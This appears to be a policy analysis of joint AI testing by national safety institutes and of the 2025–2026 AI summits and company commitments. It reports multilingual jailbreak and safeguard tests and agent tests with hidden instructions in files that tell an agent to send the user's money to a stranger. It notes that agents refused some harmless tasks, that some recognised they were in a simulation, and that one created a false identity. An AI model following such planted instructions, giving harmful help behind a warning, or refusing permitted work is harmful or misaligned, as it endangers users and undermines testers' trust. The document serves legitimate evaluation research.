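In October and November 2024, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly to test Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that they wanted to compare methods and did not expect new findings about safety. They accepted that two of their three benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, were probably too easy for current models. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 consists of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages do not answer.

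On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the American team measured 96.4 percent accuracy and the Singaporean team 89.9 percent.

Chance cannot explain a gap of 6.5 points. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, and for a score *p* on *n* problems the standard error is

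√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) ≈ 0.005

This is half a percentage point, the same as the margin the American institute reported.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could write and the way a program extracted the final answer from that text. A model scores zero on a problem if it runs out of space before reaching its answer, or if it gives the right answer in a form the program doesn't recognise. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, a net gain of about 83 problems with no change in the model.

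The scores on SQuAD2.0 also differed, this time because the teams had deliberately written different instructions to see how much it mattered, not because of a bug. These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gives).

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
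| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed and refined, with step-by-step reasoning but no examples |

Each of these SQuAD2.0 scores is a fair measurement of the same model under a different set of instructions. This variation is a serious obstacle to mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test. Suppose the benchmark measured how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and governments had agreed that any model scoring above 80 needs extra safeguards. Of the American, British and Singaporean results, only the American one would trigger the safeguards. A company that could choose its tester would choose the institute that put the least work into its prompts, because a weak test makes a dangerous capability look smaller. All three institutes had the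 same access to the model but got different scores, which illustrates the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

Governments could remove the differences by giving every institute the same prompt, but a poor prompt would then make all the scores too low. A workable agreement would also have to cover how much effort testers should put into getting a model's best performance, which is much harder to write down than a length limit. The pilot's participants suggested measures including registering experiment plans in advance and reporting a range of scores from different prompting strategies.

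The American institute also ran MMMLU, a test of knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, which the network presented at the Paris summit in February 2025, used those native speakers. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which tested whether two models with downloadable weights would refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving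 Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the tests in every language, a third model graded the answers, and human annotators from the institutes checked the grades.

The human annotators judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about 50 percent of the time. On privacy, English trailed the best of the other languages by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

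The automated grader was least reliable in Japanese, where it disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 percent of answers, followed by Telugu with 15 percent and Mandarin with 10.6 percent. Most often, it failed to flag answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. When asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test, for example, the model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human annotator rejected it. An institute relying only on automated grading would therefore have judged some models safer than its own staff did.

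Differences in local law caused another problem. One prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Even an accurate literal translation of a test can therefore measure something different in another country.

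The UK led a separate cyber strand on Mistral Large. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean with ten attempts at each, for a total of 800 runs. Another 130,000 runs used a benchmark that France had developed internally. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives these totals but no success rates, and warns against treating the results as evidence that a system is unsafe or fit for release. Applying a lesson from the pilot, the members agreed on their prompts and software before the cyber tests began, which made the review faster.

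### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise moved from chatbots to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine of the network's ten members took part, all except the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest exercise so far.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages and simulated tools for jobs such as reading files or sending messages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were ordinary requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of posts with a password in one of them. One agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. Pass rates in the February exercise had been far higher,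 although the models and tasks differed.

These numbers overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, the agents failed to execute about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found that this was often because they could not operate the tools well enough in Farsi to carry out the attack. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A few agents recognised that they were in a simulation, and one created a false identity while advising the user to do such things responsibly.

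The automated graders were less reliable for agents than for chatbots. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were usually too lenient, for example when an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. With this much disagreement, a pass from an automated grader is weak evidence, and a government relying on it would need people to check a large share of the transcripts.

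In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on two sets of hacking tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents the Office's role as a contribution of technical expertise. The three institutes first ran the same baseline and then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. With the baseline instructions, the better model succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts on InterCode, the easier set, and 10.5 percent on Cybench.

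Other settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) hardly helped. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, had little effect on one model, but the other's average score on InterCode fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest settings. This second model is called Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the closing recommendations. The detailed results are the better source for anyone reusing the finding.

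Faults in the tests also lowered some scores. The instructions for one code-breaking task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models would probably have found a way around such faults. Seah and colleagues still recommend checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to exclude failures caused by the test environment.

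### Which institutes could run the tests

Joint testing did not give every member the ability to test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which recorded what each institute did in all three exercises, the leading institutes ran the models each time and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three. Australia ran tests in both of the 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in July 2025. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs.

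Kenya's role grew. In February 2025 its staff annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and by July they had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. The automated graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to spot those errors had little control over the grading tools. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published reports may understate what the participants did, and that Canada and Kenya may have preferred their roles. Money is not the only explanation, since Canada is on the list.

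An institute that cannot run a model cannot repeat a foreign test, so in practice mutual recognition would mean taking the result on trust. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would take the leading institutes some time, but it is probably the least demanding way to find out whether their methods work when other institutes use them.

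### "Safety" disappears from the names

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British AI Safety Institute became the first institute to change its name, to the AI Security Institute. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links the change to a sharper focus on national security. The government said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute remained part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and continued its testing work, including its leading role in the July exercise.

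The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST, the federal standards agency. CAISI's new instructions included evaluating foreign rivals' AI systems and opposing unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. It continued voluntary testing with companies, and that work later expanded. The reorganisation may partly explain why no American institute took part in the July exercise soon afterwards, although the British, Australian and EU testers used CAISI's publicly available version of Cybench.

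After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate the network and emphasized public trust as a condition for adopting AI. All ten members stayed, including the United States, the network's first chair.

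Singapore and Canada still use the name "AI safety institute", while France's body is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Japan and South Korea set up their institutes inside existing technology agencies, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission.

The new name fits the network's work since the pilot, which had been to work out how to measure models. That work is narrower than the plans of 2024. AI-generated content was one of three priorities at the launch, but it does not feature in the 2025 announcement or in the guidance that followed. The network has also published nothing to suggest that members jointly monitor harms and incidents, as the Seoul statement had proposed.

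### Guidance instead of tests in 2026

Adan and colleagues looked for further joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none. The network turned to written guidance instead. In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, it published a list of points its members agreed on and questions they had yet to settle. The UK's AI Security Institute released the list as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and NIST, the American standards agency, announced it in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

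The members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first best-practice document, which is for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep logs and find bugs. Much of this addresses faults that the joint exercises had exposed. The members intend the document to complement NIST's guidance, AI 800-2, and plan to work on agents next.

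The advice to use comparable settings can conflict with the advice to get the best performance, as the SQuAD2.0 results showed. If each institute keeps improving its prompts until the model does as well as it can, the score depends partly on the skill of its staff. Each institute could instead report two scores, one with common settings and one with its best effort. Governments could use the first to compare models and the second to get a better idea of the danger.

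None of this guidance is binding. As of December 2026, no standards body is known to have adopted a network method as a formal standard, and no government is known to have made one a legal test or a condition of release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the American framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. The White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it draws on the joint exercises. The EU's AI Office could apply what it learned to its own enforcement, but that would be the EU's decision.

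Shared software is the nearest thing the institutes have to a common standard. They used Inspect, a free testing program from the UK institute, in the pilot and again for the cyber tests of 2025, alongside Singapore's Moonshot. Anyone can download the translated prompts from the February exercise. These results are useful because an institute joining the network could start with working tools.

The joint exercises were not designed to support any decision about a model, which does not fit well with the network's recent advice. In July 2026 the French institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources first ask what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The exercises tested models that were already public, and the network kept the models anonymous in the July 2025 report and in the detailed results of the language tests, so no regulator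 or customer could have acted on the scores. This design was reasonable for a first attempt at common methods in 2024, but it is harder to defend after three exercises.

### Whether technical cooperation outlasts politics

Supporters of the network can point to its survival through a change of American president and new names for both the network and its two most prominent institutes. The United States was still a member in July 2026. Engineers can share code and test logs even if their ministers disagree about AI, and an administration sceptical of AI safety can accept the word "measurement". Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that the network was more than a platform for "exchanging notes" and that the institutes were "taking joint action", according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

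Some of this cooperation would have happened without the network. The American and British institutes had agreed in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, to carry out at least one joint test. The network made the clearest difference in the work on languages, because Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the others would probably not have worked together to translate and annotate the same prompts otherwise.

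In the week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether Britain's apparent reluctance to make testing mandatory and the uncertain future of the American institute would hamper the new cooperation. Both concerns proved justified. Britain still relies on companies to submit models voluntarily, and the United States missed the only exercise the network has published since the American institute was reorganised. Coordinating the network also gave Britain no claim to early access when, in September 2026, the White House reportedly insisted on testing new models first.

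The sceptics have the stronger case on frontier safety. The cooperation that survived was the kind governments and companies could most easily accept, since nobody gives up a commercial secret or delays a product when institutes test a public model and compare results. It could still prove useful later, because a government that wants to rely on foreign tests will first need common methods, which take years to agree on. To influence a model's release, the network could ask several institutes to run the same test independently before the release and publish any differences. The American and British institutes came close to this in 2024 when they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A repeat with more members would need the company's consent and, under the policy reported in September 2026, the American government's approval.

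## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: wider agreement, less on frontier safety

The Paris and New Delhi summits attracted far more signatories than Bletchley Park or Seoul, but neither main text mentions severe risks from frontier AI. Sixty countries and organisations backed the Paris statement of February 2025, and 92 backed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. Governments and companies made many specific promises around the two summits, mostly to spend money, train workers or widen access to AI.

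### The Paris statement and the two refusals

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, global governance, and trust, which included safety.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* has six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; improving its effects on work; making it sustainable; and strengthening international cooperation. Safety appears in only one of these priorities, as one of seven qualities. The signatories also praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and note the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risk they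 promise to keep addressing is the risk to the integrity of information.

Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The United States gave its reasons mainly through a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The UK had almost the opposite complaint, with a government spokesperson saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. British officials denied that they were trying to please Washington. Firmer wording on governance might have won over the UK, but it would probably have made the United States even less likely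 to sign.

Governments adopted no shared risk thresholds in Paris, although ministers had begun work on them in Seoul with the Paris summit as their target. The OECD had asked for public comments on the subject in the summer of 2024, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. The ministers had not made any country responsible for a draft, so nobody had to explain the outcome. The statement also does not record which companies had met the Paris deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

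### What Paris launched

The Paris summit produced several initiatives that had funding or members. Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. More than 90 companies, countries and organisations joined a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free online safety tools, started with about $27 million. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France.

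None of these concerned frontier safety. ROOST comes closest in name, but its tools help websites find child abuse material and other harmful content. Some governments also signed a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. That danger is grave, but it depends more on how armies use AI than on how capable the newest general-purpose models are.

The frontier safety work presented in Paris came from the earlier summits. It included the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report and the AI safety institutes' tests of two models in ten languages. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

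### The New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It comes closest to these subjects in a short section called "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation.

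"Voluntary" occurs ten times. The signatories "take note" of documents and initiatives in six places, which is about the least that diplomats can do with a document they have agreed to mention. The initiatives include:

- a charter on spreading access to AI resources;
- the Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another;
- a network of scientific institutions that use AI;
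- a playbook on training workers.

The signatories also "recognize" a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices. It could include tools for testing frontier models, but nobody has to contribute or use them.

Summaries of the Declaration tend to make it sound firmer than it is. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, describes the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access. In the Declaration, the signatories take note of the charter, which is a voluntary and non-binding framework. The Carnegie Endowment said the Global AI Impact Commons might join a "growing catalogue of well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives".

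The closest thing to a new safety body at New Delhi was the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which was not part of the Declaration. According to The Asia Group, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the network to work on safety research and build expertise in developing countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a $3 billion global fund on AI, but his call does not oblige anyone to contribute.

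### Who signed in New Delhi

Reports give different totals because countries kept joining. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, 88 in all, on 21 February. Bangladesh brought the total to 89, the number listed in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala made it 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia joined later, and the ministry's final list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

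The list includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. It also includes 26 of the 28 countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. So nearly all the governments that had warned of "catastrophic" harm accepted a text without the word "risk" just over two years later, though they may still believe the warning.

New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley where both the United States and China backed the main text. China had not joined the Seoul declaration, and the United States had refused to sign in Paris. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports that neither country sent its head of state to India and that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year.

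The United States signed the Declaration but showed no new interest in global governance. In his speech, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight and urged other countries to build on American technology (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Declaration is compatible with that position because it stresses national sovereignty and creates no duties.

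Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its objections in Paris. The New Delhi text has no more practical detail on global governance than the Paris statement and does not address national security either. If these were Britain's real objections in 2025, it should have objected again. American support for the text probably made signing easier.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

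On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) includes a transcript of the minister's speech. In Vaishnaw's spoken version, the first commitment is "advancing understanding of real-world AI usage through anonymized and aggregated insights", to support policy on jobs, skills and economic change. The second is "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations" so that AI "works effectively across languages and across countries". He introduced "two significant commitments" and then read out four, but the last two largely repeated the second.

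Neither commitment deals with dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds or what a company should do if it cannot make a model safe. All seven non-Indian companies above had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which covered all three topics.

Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reports that companies may publish their usage data directly or through international collaborations, and that they will work together on tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages. According to The Asia Group, the companies will publish the usage data by the next summit and are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework.

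| Question | Usage data | Tests in more languages |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the act? | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What is the act? | Publish anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use AI | Improve evaluations across languages and cultures |
| By when? | The next summit, in June 2027 | No date |
| Who checks? | Anyone can see whether a company has published | The company describes its own progress |
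| What follows if the party does not do it? | Nothing | Nothing |

Critics often say that no mechanism tracks these promises. Digital Watch lists timelines, measures of success and oversight among the questions the announcement left open. The criticism is slightly too strong for the usage data, which has a deadline and a possible reporting channel. It is fair for the language tests, because a company could add one Hindi benchmark and say that it has strengthened its evaluations. In both cases, companies report on themselves, and nobody is responsible for listing those that report nothing.

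The usage commitment also seems to have had little additional effect on companies that were already publishing such data. In July 2026 Anthropic cited its Economic Index, an analysis of millions of anonymised conversations with its Claude models, as part of its work on the New Delhi commitments. It had launched the index in February 2025, a year before the summit, and had since published six editions. In September 2025 OpenAI had released a large study of how people use ChatGPT. Such companies can comply by continuing to publish. The commitment could matter more for signatories that have published little, and for making different companies' figures comparable.

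The language commitment is more relevant to frontier safety than its wording suggests. Its stated purpose is to make AI work well for more people, but multilingual testing can also reveal where safeguards fail. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it.

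The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, connects multilingual testing to frontier safety in its July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which cites the New Delhi commitments. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or advanced cyberattacks are mostly in English. Attackers can use other languages. A model might also know more than an English test reveals, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages.

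When a safeguard fails in Telugu, testers may not know whether the fault lies in the model or in the filters a company adds to its product. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing the two separately. A company could run such tests to meet the New Delhi commitment, but it could also meet it by testing only whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Telugu.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI safety, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these subjects out.

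### The four summits compared

Seoul has two entries in the comparison below because the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement had different signatories and contents.

| Text | Signatories | Sentences on severe risk | Acts owed by a named party | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | About six | None | None |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | None | None |
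| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Several | None, but a joint plan to develop risk thresholds | The Paris summit, as a target |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | None | None |

The governments' five main summit texts do not show AI diplomacy moving from principles to implementation, although supporters of the summits often describe it that way. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, discusses the Seoul company pledges under the heading "Advancing Concrete Commitments" and describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured process. But none of the five government texts gives a named country a specific task, and the only one with a joint task and a target date did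 not lead to agreed thresholds. At the end of the New Delhi Declaration, the signatories still look forward to "translating these aspirations into concrete actions".

The implementation commitments have always been in documents separate from the declarations. Commitments on frontier safety became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul, but Paris and New Delhi added nothing comparable. Companies and institutes continued their earlier work without new requests from the summits.

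### Implementation of investment and access

The claim is more accurate for investment and access to AI. Figures from Nolan and The Asia Group show that several promises made around the New Delhi summit specify a party, an amount and a date.

| Promise | Party | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Invest $110 billion in AI and data infrastructure | Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | Seven years |
| Invest $100 billion in data centres powered by renewables | Adani Group | 2035 |
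| Buy 20,000 high-end AI chips | Indian government (a target) | Six months |
| Train 20 million Indian workers in AI | Microsoft | 2028 |
| Invest $50 billion across the Global South | Microsoft | 2030 |

If Reliance has spent only $20 billion by 2033, for example, its accounts should show that it has missed its target by $90 billion.

The totals still deserve some caution. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India within two years, and Nolan suggests that Indian conglomerates account for much of it. Yet the two largest pledges run for seven years and about nine. If Reliance and Adani spend at an even pace, their contribution over the first two years will be:

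(110 × 2/7) + (100 × 2/9) ≈ $54 billion

That leaves nearly three-quarters of the total to come from other investors or faster spending. The summit's additional effect is smaller still, because some companies repeated plans they already had. The Asia Group describes Microsoft's $50 billion as a pre-existing commitment and says Google reiterated a $15 billion data centre project. Companies build data centres because they expect customers, though a summit is a good place to announce them.

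Access initiatives are harder to measure than investment. A worker can complete a course without using AI afterwards, and a charter on affordable computing power does not by itself lower the price. Some of the initiatives could still help countries that cannot build frontier models, and summits are a reasonable place to start them, but these initiatives do not make the models safer.

### Whether wider participation weakened the safety work

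Many people who wanted the summits to concentrate on frontier safety think that expansion diluted their original purpose. TIME describes the summits as originally a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Paris's focus on opportunity disappointed some civil society groups. The New Delhi summit drew more than 500,000 people over five days, by The Asia Group's count, and some policymakers told Nolan that it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

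A declaration that needs the agreement of 90 governments is also likely to be diluted, because it can include only what the most reluctant of them will accept. Many of those governments have no frontier developer to regulate and have much more urgent worries, such as whether their schools and hospitals will be able to afford AI.

The opposing view is that the earlier summits were too exclusive to represent the world. The 28 countries at Bletchley were less than 15 percent of the UN's 193 members, and only three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were African. The ten countries in the Seoul leaders' declaration were about 5 percent. Companies sell their models almost everywhere, and Anthropic, for example, offers Claude in more than 170 countries. Most people who could be harmed if a model fails therefore live in countries that had no part in the Seoul talks on what level of risk is intolerable.

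Wider participation can also improve the technical work. Canada, Kenya, Singapore and others helped the institutes find that safeguards and automated graders performed worse in some languages, which English-speaking testers could easily have missed. Twelve African countries signed in New Delhi, which made the balance somewhat fairer. But the 90 countries that signed are only 47 percent of the UN's members, and Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa did not sign.

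The legitimacy argument is a good reason to include more countries, but it does not explain why the safety content had to be dropped. The timing suggests that the growing number of countries was not the main cause. The work on thresholds, which involved 27 countries and the EU, had failed to produce an agreement before the summits reached their later size. The clearest opposition to discussing safety in Paris came from the United States, which had taken part in the summits from the start. The company commitments in New Delhi also left out severe risks, although they did not need the approval of 90 governments.

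The hosts' priorities and the change in American policy probably explain more of the loss of frontier safety content than the larger membership does. Each host sets its summit's agenda, and France wanted investment while India wanted development. Still, the larger membership makes that content harder to restore, because more governments could object to any proposal.

### Proposals to reform the summits

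In July 2026, researchers convened by Oxford's Martin School proposed a way to keep both the summits' wide membership and their safety work. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), including Yoshua Bengio, argue that the summits still rely on informal structures, host-driven agendas and a temporary secretariat, which limits their long-term effect. The group renews several recommendations from a January 2025 memo.

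The central proposal is a two-track model of participation, meant to keep growing public engagement from displacing sustained work on frontier AI governance. A broad track could deal with access, skills and development, and a narrower one with subjects such as thresholds and testing. Deciding who belongs in the narrower track is difficult, because if only countries with frontier developers take part, the rest of the world is again excluded from the decisions that matter most. Letting the smaller group draft proposals and the larger one question them in public would reduce this problem but not remove it.

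Velasco and colleagues also want a more durable secretariat and coordinated agendas. A new host can drop its predecessor's unfinished work without deciding to, which is roughly what happened to the thresholds. A permanent staff could track promises, ask each party for an update and put overdue items on the next agenda. Washington would probably resist a body with any power over AI companies, given Kratsios's speech, but a small record-keeping office would be easier to accept.

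They also propose technical meetings alongside the summits. A two-day event with heads of government cannot settle how to measure a dangerous capability. Specialists could meet several times between summits and bring the politicians a draft with the remaining disagreements marked. The network of AI safety institutes already meets this way, but its members have no mandate to draft thresholds for the summit.

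Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, offered a simpler remedy. In *Building Momentum*, published a week after the New Delhi summit, it promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". It planned to review achievements with others at a UN technology summit and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also promised regular calls from spring 2026 to develop recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

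Partnership on AI's plan to track progress would fill an obvious gap, but it sets no date for the first results. The organization would also have to judge some of its own member companies. The work requires care, as the announcement itself shows. It credits the New Delhi Declaration with an emphasis on usage data and multilingual models, which are actually the subjects of the separate company commitments. If Partnership on AI repeated this mistake in its tracking, it would hold 90 governments to promises that only the companies had made.

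### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland has adopted little of this so far. In August 2026 its government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit. The official plans, as BAKOM describes them, include a series of preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, but no lasting secretariat, separate track for frontier AI or system for tracking earlier promises. Some of these events could serve as the technical meetings the Oxford group wants, if the organisers gave them a specific question to settle.

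To prepare for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, the Swiss government invited the foundation ICT4Peace to hold a workshop, which had around 40 participants, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) also drew on 55 written submissions, 52 of which had substantive answers. The consultation produced many ideas, but the organisers are not obliged to adopt any of them.

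There is slightly more continuity between hosts than before. The United Arab Emirates had already emerged as the 2028 host when Switzerland confirmed its summit, and Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said his country looked forward to working with it. The two countries could agree now that the 2028 summit will review what governments and companies promise in 2027. Participants in Geneva will also have earlier promises to review, because the usage data that companies committed to in New Delhi is due by the time the summit opens on 21 June.

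## Company reporting under the G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on generative AI, produced the only international scheme in which AI companies regularly answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. By November 2026, 44 organisations had published at least one report, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The OECD, which runs the scheme, checks that each report is complete but does not verify the answers.

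### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to applying the code (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023).

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Developers should test their models before and after release, partly with independent outside testers, publish a report on each significant new model, and protect model weights from theft. They should consider the risks of models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves, or train other models. These actions focus much more on frontier safety than the G7's earlier AI promises did.

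The code is "voluntary guidance". Several of its sentences begin "organizations commit to", although the governments wrote it and no company signed it. The G7 made one promise of its own, to develop proposals for monitoring whether companies follow the code.

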